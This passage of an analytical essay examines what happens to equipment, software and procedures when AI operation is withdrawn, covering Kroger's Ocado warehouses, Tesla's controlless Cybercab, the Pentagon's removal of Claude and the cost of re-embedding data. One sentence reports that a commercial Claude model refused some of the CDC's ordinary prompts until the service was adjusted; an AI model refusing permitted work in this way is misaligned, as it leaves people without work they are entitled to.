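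There is no clear sign that either company held up the other, though one may have used its position to get better terms when they amended and restated their agreement after 2018. The exit payment is not in itself evidence of hold-up. If the contract set the amount in advance, Ocado was only enforcing terms that both had accepted. If the companies negotiated it in 2025, the amount would be better evidence of their relative bargaining power.

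Better contract terms could have reduced the payments to Ocado, but they would not have brought more orders to Pleasant Prairie. Kroger limited its losses more effectively by stopping at eight warehouses instead of building all 20.

### The remaining warehouses and the stores in 2026

Ocado said that Kroger would keep operating its five remaining automated warehouses, which serve Monroe, Atlanta, Dallas, Denver and Detroit. Kroger had ordered more capacity for Detroit and still planned to open one new site.

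Keeping the five warehouses is consistent with writing them down, because their original cost no longer affects whether they are worth keeping. The $585 million of lease debt is a reason for Kroger to hesitate before closing more, although $342 million of it was due within a year.

Kroger's commitment to its automated warehouses seems to have weakened over the winter. In its report for the quarter to November 2025, the company said it would continue to use them where demand was dense. In its annual report, it says that "at the present time" it continues to evaluate their "performance and sustainability" in such areas, and it adds a better cost structure as a further condition.

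WarehouseAutomation.ca's *Kroger and Ocado* reports that Kroger also planned to close the Nashville spoke of its warehouse network in early 2026, eliminating more than 130 jobs.

Kroger also planned to close 60 supermarkets over 18 months, only about 2 percent of its stores, and had shut at least 39 of them by August (Chu, 2026, *Major supermarket chain closes at least 39 stores*). Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses* reports that Kroger planned to open 30 others in the same period. If the company closes more of its robotic warehouses, it will still have stores to take over the orders in most of the areas they serve.

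## Robotaxis built without a steering wheel

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat electric taxi, entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Unlike Kroger's storage grids, which have no room for people, a Cybercab has room for a driver but no controls. Removing the human interface is a form of physical specificity because only software can operate the car, even though its motor, brakes and tyres are much like those of any other. The software in today's robotaxis is modern AI trained on driving data, unlike the central program that directed Auckland's carriers.

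### What the regulator is examining

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks them afterwards. Tesla certified the Cybercab as meeting every applicable federal safety standard and did not ask for an exemption. On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an audit, AQ26002, into how Tesla had reached that conclusion. The opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. Only dozens were carrying passengers at launch, according to *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026).

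NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to a car with no driver. The brake standard is the hardest to get around because it requires that the main brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". In *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, Lambert (2026) expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers never covered a vehicle that does all the driving itself.

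On 10 September NHTSA followed the audit with a special order containing 21 requests. Tesla had to answer under oath and faced penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes three of the requests as a sequence, in which NHTSA asks whether a human can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car, and, if so, how removing them complies with the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment.

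The first request is a legal question, but the answer would also show how specific the Cybercab is to AI operation. If the production car has mountings and connections for a wheel and a brake pedal, Tesla could probably adapt it for drivers, as Konecranes did with Auckland's carriers. If Tesla has removed them, an engineer would have to design them again. The prototypes suggest that the basic design can accommodate controls. Teslarati, an enthusiast site, reports that earlier test cars had temporary steering wheels and pedals. Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* reports that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in 2025 that the company would fit them if necessary.

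Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the order, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla has answered, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of the reply was a single sentence in which Tesla declared the whole file confidential.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, took the same position in 2022 with a vehicle that also has no manual controls. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Zoox and NHTSA were in a standoff for about two years before Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026. An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 Cybercabs a year, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build millions.

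### Waymo's cars and the Cruise Origin

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has mostly used the Jaguar I-Pace, an ordinary electric car to which it adds sensors and computers. Its newer Ojai, built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, was designed as a robotaxi but still has a steering wheel and pedals. Richman (2026) reports in *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* that Waymo has considered dropping them and that only federal rules prevent it from doing so.

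General Motors went further than Waymo but later gave up. In January 2020, its subsidiary Cruise unveiled the Origin, a box-shaped vehicle with no controls and six seats in two facing rows. General Motors applied for an exemption in 2022 and was still waiting in October 2023, when one of Cruise's other driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise stopped service nationwide.

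In July 2024 General Motors halted the Origin indefinitely, before it had entered commercial service. In a letter to shareholders, the chief executive, Mary Barra, said that the Origin's unusual design had left it facing regulatory uncertainty and that Cruise could use the next Chevrolet Bolt, an ordinary electric car, at a much lower cost per vehicle. Transport Topics also cites regulatory uncertainty as part of the cause. General Motors recorded a charge of $583 million that quarter, which reflected both the halt and the earlier suspension of Cruise's service. The charge is not a cost of returning to human operation, for the same reason that Auckland's write-off is not. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis altogether.

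Cruise's fleet in service had consisted of modified Bolts with steering wheels. In 2025 General Motors put some of them back on American highways with human drivers, to help develop driver assistance for the cars it sells. This is limited evidence, since it involved only some of the Bolts and they were worth far less in that job than as robotaxis. But General Motors had both kinds of car left over from the same lost business, and it could drive only the ones with steering wheels.

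### What each vehicle is worth without its software

The table compares the options if the driving software is withdrawn permanently, either because a regulator bans it or because its maker abandons it. Most of the entries are inferences from the designs, since there is little practical experience apart from the Bolts.

| Option | Waymo's cars | Cybercab | Cruise Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | Yes, immediately | No | No |
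| Remote help | Not without driving software | Not without driving software | Not without driving software |
| Detachable controller | Unnecessary | Perhaps, for short moves | Perhaps, for short moves |
| Retrofitted controls | Unnecessary | Probably possible, at unknown cost | Only with a new cabin |
| Another company's software | Possible, with new sensors and computers | Difficult without Tesla's cooperation | Difficult without General Motors' cooperation |
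| Scrap and spare parts | Last resort | Likely if a retrofit costs too much | Likely |

Waymo's remote staff normally advise the driving software rather than steer the car. The software requests information, for instance about whether a lane is open, and uses the answer to drive, so this kind of help cannot work without it. Driving a car entirely from a distance requires different technology, which the brake rule that NHTSA proposed in June 2026 would restrict. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that in a car without manual controls, onboard systems would have to control the brakes, and a setup that relied only on outside commands would not be allowed.

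A detachable controller could move a Cybercab onto a truck or across a depot, which makes the car easier to recover but doesn't generate fares.

A car retrofitted for a human driver could earn fares, but fewer of them. The driver would occupy one of the Cybercab's two seats, leaving room for one passenger. The Origin has more seats but a worse layout, since half of them face backwards and a driver needs a forward-facing seat with a clear view of the road. The owner would also have to add whatever else a human driver needs, such as mirrors, and show that the finished vehicle met the standards for ordinary cars.

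Another company's software would also be a poor substitute for Tesla's in a Cybercab. Tesla's system relies on cameras, while Waymo's also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so neither company could expect its software to drive the other's cars. The Cybercab is therefore specific to its supplier as well as to AI operation, whereas in a Waymo Jaguar only the equipment that Waymo added is specific to the supplier.

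In an example with invented figures, a conventional car with robotaxi equipment costs $80,000 and sells for $30,000 as a used car once the equipment is removed. A two-seater without controls costs $30,000, roughly the ceiling Musk set for the Cybercab in 2024. Fitting controls would cost $15,000 and produce a used car worth $18,000, a net gain of $3,000. The owner scraps the two-seater instead, because scrap and spare parts would bring in $4,000.

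| | Conventional car | Car without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Best value without the software | $30,000 | $4,000 |
| Loss | $50,000 | $26,000 |
| Share of cost lost | 63% | 87% |

The car without controls is more specific, yet its owner loses about half as much money. A company that can make such a car cheaply enough may be right to build it even if the software could fail. But the loss in the table is mostly a sunk cost. To keep carrying passengers, the owner of the conventional cars can put drivers in them without converting anything. The owner of the cars without controls has to buy ordinary cars, at perhaps $30,000 each less the $4,000 from scrap, or sign up drivers who bring their own, as Uber does. Signing up drivers requires little new capital and will remain possible as long as plenty of people still drive for a living.

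Tesla's fleet includes robotaxis with and without steering wheels. Outlook Business notes that its older robotaxis in Texas and Florida are Model Ys, which keep their steering wheels and pedals. If Tesla had to withdraw its software from the whole fleet, it could still sell the Model Ys to ordinary drivers.

### Recovering a stalled robotaxi

Temporary failures are far more common than permanent ones, and they show more directly why a steering wheel is useful. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests left some cars waiting for an answer and adding to the congestion. It suspended the service, told its cars to pull over, and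 sent them back to their depots in stages.

Remote help was enough for most of the cars because their software still worked. When it isn't enough, somebody has to go to the car. Waymo has its own roadside staff and pays tow-truck operators, and its instructions for emergency crews explain how to take manual control and drive a car out of the way. In June 2022, a group of Cruise's Bolts blocked a San Francisco street for hours until employees moved them.

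A car without controls needs a tow truck or a detachable controller in the same situation. That is a minor expense when one car breaks down, but a software fault or a network failure can stop a whole fleet at once. If towing takes an hour per car, ten tow trucks would need 20 hours to clear 200 cars. If the cars had controls, fifty people who each took half an hour per car could clear them in two hours, and a city has many more people who can drive than tow trucks.

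### Safety rules that assume a driver

Federal rules have kept American cars drivable by people, although NHTSA did not write them for that purpose. The brake standard dates from 1995, when every car had a driver, and it requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Other standards cover the gear display, windscreen wipers and mirrors. The lighting standard calls for turn signals that cancel when the driver turns the steering wheel back. However, Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* reports that NHTSA confirmed that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal.

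The limit on exemptions similarly affects how much money is tied up in cars that only software can drive. At $30,000 a car, 2,500 exempt vehicles a year would tie up $75 million, compared with $30 billion for a million Cybercabs.

An exempt vehicle also depends on the regulator's continued permission. NHTSA attaches operating terms to an exemption and can change them as the technology develops or safety problems appear, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). If the terms became stricter, a company with ordinary cars could use human drivers, but Zoox could not do so with its present vehicles.

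NHTSA has proposed removing these requirements for cars without manual controls. In March 2026 it proposed dropping the rules on gear-position displays, wipers and defrosters for such cars, though makers could still fit this equipment. On 26 June it proposed changes to the brake rules, which Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes. The brake pedal and manual parking-brake control would become optional, but cars would still have to stop within the same distance. A brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat instead of only the driver's.

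None of these proposals is about the steering wheel itself, but NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in a July interview that requiring manual controls in a vehicle no human will ever drive "doesn't make any sense". Transport Topics reported that it was unclear whether NHTSA planned to change the rules involving steering wheels. NHTSA has to address at least the lighting standard, and it lists lighting and mirrors among the eight sets of rules it is rewriting. Existing standards stay in force until it finishes. The Next Web's *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it* predicted that NHTSA would adopt the brake rule before the end of 2026, which would remove one of the main objections to the Cybercab without any change to the car.

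NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says that once the updates are complete, makers may no longer need exemptions for individual vehicles. The limit of 2,500 a year would then not affect cars that meet the new standards.

The proposals also discourage makers from keeping a simple wheel and brake for emergencies. A car with manually operated driving controls would have to meet all the existing requirements, including those for mirrors, wipers and displays, while a car without them would not. A controller stored at the depot would probably not count as a manual control, because NHTSA's definition, added in 2022, concerns controls that an occupant is in a position to use. Makers that drop the steering wheel will therefore probably drop everything else that only a driver needs, and each omitted part would add to the cost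 of converting the car later.

### Arguments for and against removing the controls

The clearest argument for removing manual controls is that passengers then cannot interfere with the driving. Sidley Austin notes that a passenger might press a brake pedal by accident and override the software, and Crowell & Moring add that someone might do it on purpose. A maker could reduce this risk by disconnecting the pedal while the software drives, but then the pedal must reconnect reliably when a person needs it.

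Removing the controls also frees space and saves the cost of parts. The space is valuable in a vehicle like the Origin, where it allowed two rows of passengers to face each other. The savings are less certain. Barra expected the Bolt, which has a steering wheel, to cost much less than the Origin, presumably in part because an ordinary car shares its parts and factory with many others. The Origin was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cost of the controls. Tesla hopes to get the savings of mass production from the Cybercab itself, but that depends on selling or running very many of them.

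The common objection to removing the steering wheel, that passengers cannot take over in an emergency, is weaker than it looks. A robotaxi passenger may be a child, drunk, or asleep, and Waymo does not let passengers drive even though its cars have steering wheels. Passengers instead need a reliable way to tell the car to stop. According to Sidley Austin, NHTSA has so far taken no position on how that should work.

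The better reasons to keep the controls are that staff can move a stalled car and the owner can use or sell it if the software fails. Carscoops suggests a compromise in which Tesla would build the Cybercab without controls for its own fleet and with them for private buyers who want to drive some of the time. Tesla would then be producing a tested set of controls, which would probably make retrofitting the fleet version much cheaper.

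## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense ordered its staff and contractors to remove Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, from its systems within 180 days. The Pentagon stood to lose prompts, workflows, security approvals and its users' experience, most of which were specific to a supplier. Because Claude is software, the Pentagon had no equipment to modify, whereas Auckland had to convert its carriers and the owner of a Cybercab would have to fit the missing controls. Most of Claude's work went to other AI models, and one official described a few tasks that went back to people.

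### How the military used Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on classified government networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic made it available there through a partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a defence software company. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

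Claude also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that AI helped the military quickly identify possible targets during the war with Iran.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described Claude as working more like a chatbot than an independent agent. She said it sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Removing Claude therefore left the underlying software and data in place. This design decision probably did more than any other to limit the cost of removal.

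### The dispute and the order

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two that had always been in its military terms, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, feared that a guardrail or a refusal could put troops at risk during combat. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts.

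A federal court in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The two cases concern separate statutes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will. Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, so Anthropic could win in court and still not get the work back.

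The Pentagon's chief information officer sent the removal order on 5 March, which put the deadline at 1 September. Several civilian agencies needed far less time. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude almost immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. These agencies had probably built less around Claude, though blocking access is also much easier than finding another way to do the work.

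### What the Pentagon had built around Claude

The table lists the main assets. Its second and third columns are inferences from how each asset works.

| Asset | Use with another AI model | Use by people without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | After testing and some rewriting | Some, as written instructions |
| Automated workflows and agents | After partial rebuilding | None, people would do each step themselves |
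| Code written with Claude Code | Same as before | Same as before, unless the program calls an AI model |
| Security approvals for Claude | None, each model needs its own | None |
| Users' knowledge of Claude's errors | Little, and it could mislead them | None |

Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A prompt is text that tells a model what to do, and a workflow is a series of automated tasks, some of which may call the model. A Reuters source said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon staff had also created agents to search large amounts of data, and developers expected to lose them. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out several steps by itself.

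Claude Code was also popular for ordinary programming. After losing it, developers wrote new software more slowly or with another tool, but the programs they had already written with it kept running. People may still find that code hard to maintain.

Anthropic's staff were another complementary asset. Michael said that Claude had become "deeply embedded" and that rival companies had been less active in providing forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside the customer and adapt the product to its needs. Anthropic's engineers made the Pentagon's systems more useful and probably also more specific to Claude.

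### Why changing the model was the easy part

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Software like Maven sends text to a model and gets text back, so an engineer can send the text to a different model in minutes. The Pentagon was also used to replacing models, because a Claude model can't be updated like ordinary software and each new version completely replaces the old one.

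Replacing the model can cause problems because other programs depend on its output. Suppose a workflow uses a prompt to get a list of place names from the model, and the next program marks them on a map. If the new model adds a polite sentence before the list, that program may fail. If the model leaves out two of the names, the program will run normally but produce an incomplete map, which is worse because people may not notice.

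Even two versions of Claude could respond differently to the same request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service to suit the agency's work.

Replacing a model can take more work in testing than in repairs. Suppose a platform has 200 workflows of five steps each, and a new model handles 98 percent of the steps as well as the old one did. If the failures are independent, all five steps work in about 90 percent of the workflows (0.98⁵), so about 19 need repair. If testing takes two days per workflow and a repair takes five, the repairs take about 95 days of work and the testing takes 400, because all 200 workflows must be tested to find the broken ones.

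Security approval was another obstacle to changing suppliers. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers repeated their security tests and evaluations for every new Claude model. They would have tested Claude's next version anyway, so only the testing beyond that resulted from leaving Anthropic.

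Approval of the supplier is more clearly specific. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and no other company can use it. OpenAI nevertheless announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and the Pentagon also brought in Elon Musk's xAI. Either these companies had already completed much of the vetting, or the Pentagon vetted them faster.

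Of these assets, users' knowledge is the hardest to replace by order. People who had worked with Claude for months had learned which prompts gave poor results and which answers needed a second look. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust machines too much), expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition, because staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most skilled users were the most exposed because they had built the most customised workflows.

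### The forecast and the outcome

Two weeks after the removal order, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Counting from March 2026, it could end between March and September 2027. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months.

The Pentagon moved much faster than Saunders had suggested. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The Pentagon had narrowly missed its 1 September deadline.

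Michael's forecast for the last tenth was optimistic. Moving the first 90 percent had taken 189 days, or 21 days for each 10 percent. To finish by the end of September, the last tenth would have to go as quickly as the rest, and organisations often leave the most difficult systems until last.

Saunders and Michael may have been describing different jobs. Certifying an entire new system takes longer than certifying a new model inside an approved one, and the Pentagon kept most of the surrounding system. The Pentagon also had the unusual advantage of deciding what approval its own systems needed. With an order from the president behind it, it could put these approvals ahead of others. A hospital changing its AI supplier could not hurry its regulator in the same way.

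The 90 percent figure is also vague. Michael did not say whether it referred to systems, users or tasks, and a system may count as moved even if some of its old workflows no longer exist. As a leading figure in the dispute, Michael had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could manage without Claude. In June, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. If that is right, Maven either moved ahead of the other systems or switched quickly in the early summer.

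Accounts differ on how well the replacements worked. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither offered measurements, and both may have been right when they spoke, because AI models can change a lot in six months.

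Another official told Vincent that, with Claude on a home computer, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official's complaint was about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, rather than the model. The Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal on 31 August, beside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), but the official could not use it to build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox. The time saving is one person's estimate, but it supports Teece's point about complementary assets, that a good model was worth much less without the tools that connect it to people's work.

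### When Claude left Maven

In October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Claude, but the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven as late as the week before.

Those two accounts could both be true if the Pentagon removed the last of Claude during that week. The BBC's sources are harder to reconcile with what Michael had said in September. Maven's main functions may have moved months earlier while some older workflows still called Claude. In that case, Michael could describe the work as "transitioned" and a user could still see Claude on the screen. Michael or the sources may also have been wrong.

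Reuters' reporting from March makes it plausible that some use of Claude continued. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting the government and Anthropic to reach an agreement before the deadline.

Dixit's argument for waiting applies here too, so this was not necessarily stubbornness. A team that rebuilt its workflows in April would have wasted the effort if the Pentagon had reinstated Claude in June. Some officials and contractors were considering removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

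The Pentagon had time to replace Claude because the model kept working. Neither side in the California case disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. Hegseth had also told Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months. The military could use the old model while it tested the new ones, which limited the lost output. By contrast, a company whose model runs on the supplier's servers could lose access immediately.

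Even if the BBC's sources were right, the removal took less than eight months, well under the 12-month minimum in Saunders's range. The conflicting accounts therefore affect the date for Maven much more than the comparison with the forecast.

### Work that went back to people

The evidence that people have resumed work Claude was doing comes from one official, who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The official said Claude had been searching large datasets for information, and that in some cases staff were now doing this by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

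They could do so because the data was still in a form that ordinary software could open, and Excel is a general-purpose asset that almost every office already has. The staff had probably kept the skill too, since Claude had been on classified networks for less than a year and a half and many of them would have done the same searches by hand before it arrived. Returning to Excel needed almost no conversion or hiring, so the main cost in the formula was lost output. Saunders described the removal as "a loss of productivity" as well as an expense.

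The official did not say how many tasks went back to people, how long they took or how accurate the results were. The report also dates from only two weeks after the removal order. Staff may have used Excel for only a few weeks, until another model was ready. The tasks that people took over first were probably the easiest to do by hand.

Even a team that can do a task without AI may not be able to do enough of it. Suppose ten people run 400 searches a day with an AI model at five minutes each, which takes about 33 of their 80 working hours. If each search takes an hour by hand, the same 400 searches need 50 people. The original ten could do at most 80 searches a day, even if they did nothing else, so they would have to choose the most important fifth.

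This limit would be most serious in Maven, where the value of AI lay partly in producing possible targets faster than people could. No report describes analysts taking over that work from Claude. The case therefore shows that people could still do some of the searching after about a year of AI use, but not whether they could have run Maven at wartime speed without any AI model.

### Why review and sign-off procedures become tied to an AI tool

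*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) helps explain why approval took so much more effort than installation. It argues that an AI system's output can be valuable in two ways. The output can be useful for the task itself, as a good summary is, and it can be something an organisation is able to defend acting on later. To defend its decision, the organisation needs what the paper calls accountability assets, such as records of evidence, review procedures, permissions and a person who signs off the result.

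These assets often become co-specialised with the AI tool. In Hydari and Muzaffar's example, an AI assistant for auditors is worth more when it follows the firm's evidence standards and its work goes through the firm's review process, because otherwise nobody can rely on its conclusions. The review process is in turn worth more when the assistant gathers documents and points out anomalies for reviewers. AI agents strengthen the connection because their steps can vary from one occasion to the next, so the records have to show how the agent reached a result as well as the result itself.

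They expect an organisation to keep control of these assets if checking the output is expensive or if it cannot pass responsibility to someone else. Intelligence analysis meets both conditions. It may take an expert to tell whether a summary has missed something important, and the military remains responsible for a strike whichever company's model helped plan it.

The Pentagon kept control, as the theory predicts. It and its cloud providers evaluated Claude using prompts that resembled real tasks. They compared Claude's answers with those of earlier models and humans. Anthropic did not run or supervise the evaluations and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

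The case also suggests a refinement to the theory, because these assets were not all equally tied to Claude. The Pentagon could use the same test questions and comparison answers for ChatGPT or Grok, so the evaluation method was specific to AI operation but hardly to Anthropic. The approvals from the tests applied only to one version of one model. Reviewers' knowledge was partly specific to Claude, since some habits of careful checking work with any model while others concern Claude's particular mistakes. Hydari and Muzaffar allow the degree of co-specialisation to vary from task to task, but here it varied among the procedures surrounding the same task.

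This may be another reason the Pentagon beat Saunders's forecast. It had to repeat the tests, but it already had them and the people to run them. If Anthropic had done the evaluations and kept the records, the Pentagon would have had to start again.

They also introduce the idea of "rule debt". When employees put an organisation's rules into prompts, the rules can end up with no official owner, version history or test record. For example, a prompt might determine which intelligence reports a senior analyst sees. The organisation eventually has to find these rules, test them and check them against its official policy. Changing the model brings that work forward, because a rule that worked in Claude may work differently in Grok.

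The Pentagon's behaviour is consistent with this. It had to ask its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products, which suggests it had no complete list. This evidence is only indirect, because a list of products would not show which rules were in the prompts, and nobody has reported how many such rules the Pentagon found or lost.

The theory explains the speed of the change less well. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that a company is harder to displace when its product is co-specialised with accountability assets. In 2025 Anthropic looked like a good example, with its clearance, its approvals and no known rival on classified networks, yet the Pentagon moved most of the work off Claude in about six months. However, their argument concerns competition between companies, whereas Anthropic lost its position through a government order and did not control the most important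 of these assets. A fairer test would be a customer that wanted to change suppliers only to save money, had to satisfy an outside regulator, and had left its records with the supplier.

### More AI suppliers, the same need for AI

In March, Michael described the leadership's alarm when it realised that the military depended on one software provider "without another alternative". In September, he said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier could fall behind its rivals. Ma reports that Michael wanted all the main AI companies on the same terms for redundancy.

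A customer with no alternative is open to hold-up, though neither side's conduct fully fits the term. Anthropic did not ask for more money, and it kept its existing restrictions, although Michael regarded them as a threat to operations. The Pentagon asked for new terms after both sides had invested in the relationship, but it wanted the same terms from every AI supplier. Hegseth also warned Anthropic that the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, a power that ordinary customers lack, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

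Having several suppliers makes each of them easier to replace, but it requires ongoing testing. A second model is a ready substitute only if someone has tested the workflows with it and repeats the tests whenever either company releases a new version. In the earlier example with 200 workflows, each round of testing takes 400 days of work. The Pentagon could reduce this work by keeping a second model ready only for its most important workflows.

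Having more suppliers does not help people take over the work when AI is unavailable. If a security flaw or a court order affected all the models at once, the Pentagon would depend on whatever its staff could still do with Excel and similar tools. Staff may be getting less practice at working without AI. One official who used GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff could not bring a product into the official's office without first running it through AI at least once.

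## Software and data prepared for AI models

Pentagon staff could go back to Excel because ordinary software could still open their data. An organisation that restructures its documents and code for AI models may lose that option. Suppose an insurer has 100 million passages from policies, letters and claims files. It has made them searchable by AI, trained a model on its past decisions, given AI agents an interface for settling claims, and let other agents write most of its new software. The entries in the table are inferences from how each layer works.

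| Layer | Use with another supplier's AI | Use by people without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | Same as before | Same as before |
| Embeddings for search | None, but the new AI can make its own from the documents | None |
| Fine-tuned model | Usually none | None |
| Examples that trained it | Most of them | Some, as worked examples for new staff |
| Interface for agents | Most of it, if it follows a common standard | Only with new screens |
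| Agents' working notes | Only if they are plain text | Only if they are plain text and a reader can follow them |
| Program code | Same as before | Same as before, if enough people understand it |

### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search program can match a question about a burst pipe with a letter about water damage, even if the two share no words. Google's developer guide *Embeddings* gives a default length of 3,072 numbers.

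Software generally cannot compare one model's lists of numbers with another's. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) explains that training determines how texts lie in relation to each other, but not the exact numbers that represent them. For example, if the lists had only two numbers, model A might represent "burst pipe" as (1, 0) and "water damage" as (0.9, 0.1). Model B might have the same arrangement rotated by a quarter circle, giving (0, 1) and (−0.1, 0.9). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Within either model, the two phrases score 0.9. But if a program compares A's "burst pipe" with B's "water damage", the score is −0.1, as if the phrases were unrelated.

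Real embedding models differ by more than a rotation. Even Google's two embedding models are incompatible, and a customer who switches from one to the other has to embed all its data again. Embeddings are therefore specific to a single model, not just to a supplier.

### What it costs to embed everything again

AI suppliers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If the insurer's passages average 500 tokens, it has 50 billion tokens to process. OpenAI's product page for *text-embedding-3-large*, its best embedding model, lists a price of $0.13 per million tokens, so the job costs $6,500.

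| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost of 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, small | $0.02 | $1,000 |
| OpenAI, large | $0.13 | $6,500 |
| Google, text only | $0.15 | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, cheapest of its first generation | $4 | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, most expensive of its first generation | $200 | $10 million |

Google's price comes from its *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*, and customers who can wait for their results pay half. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. So changing models could have been a serious expense a few years ago. In 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire its first embedding models, and it promised to pay for users' re-embedding. A newer model already handled 99.9 percent of use by then, so the promise probably cost OpenAI little.

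Time is a bigger constraint than money. At OpenAI's highest published limit, 10 million tokens a minute, the insurer would need about three and a half days. A smaller customer with a limit of 1 million would need five weeks.

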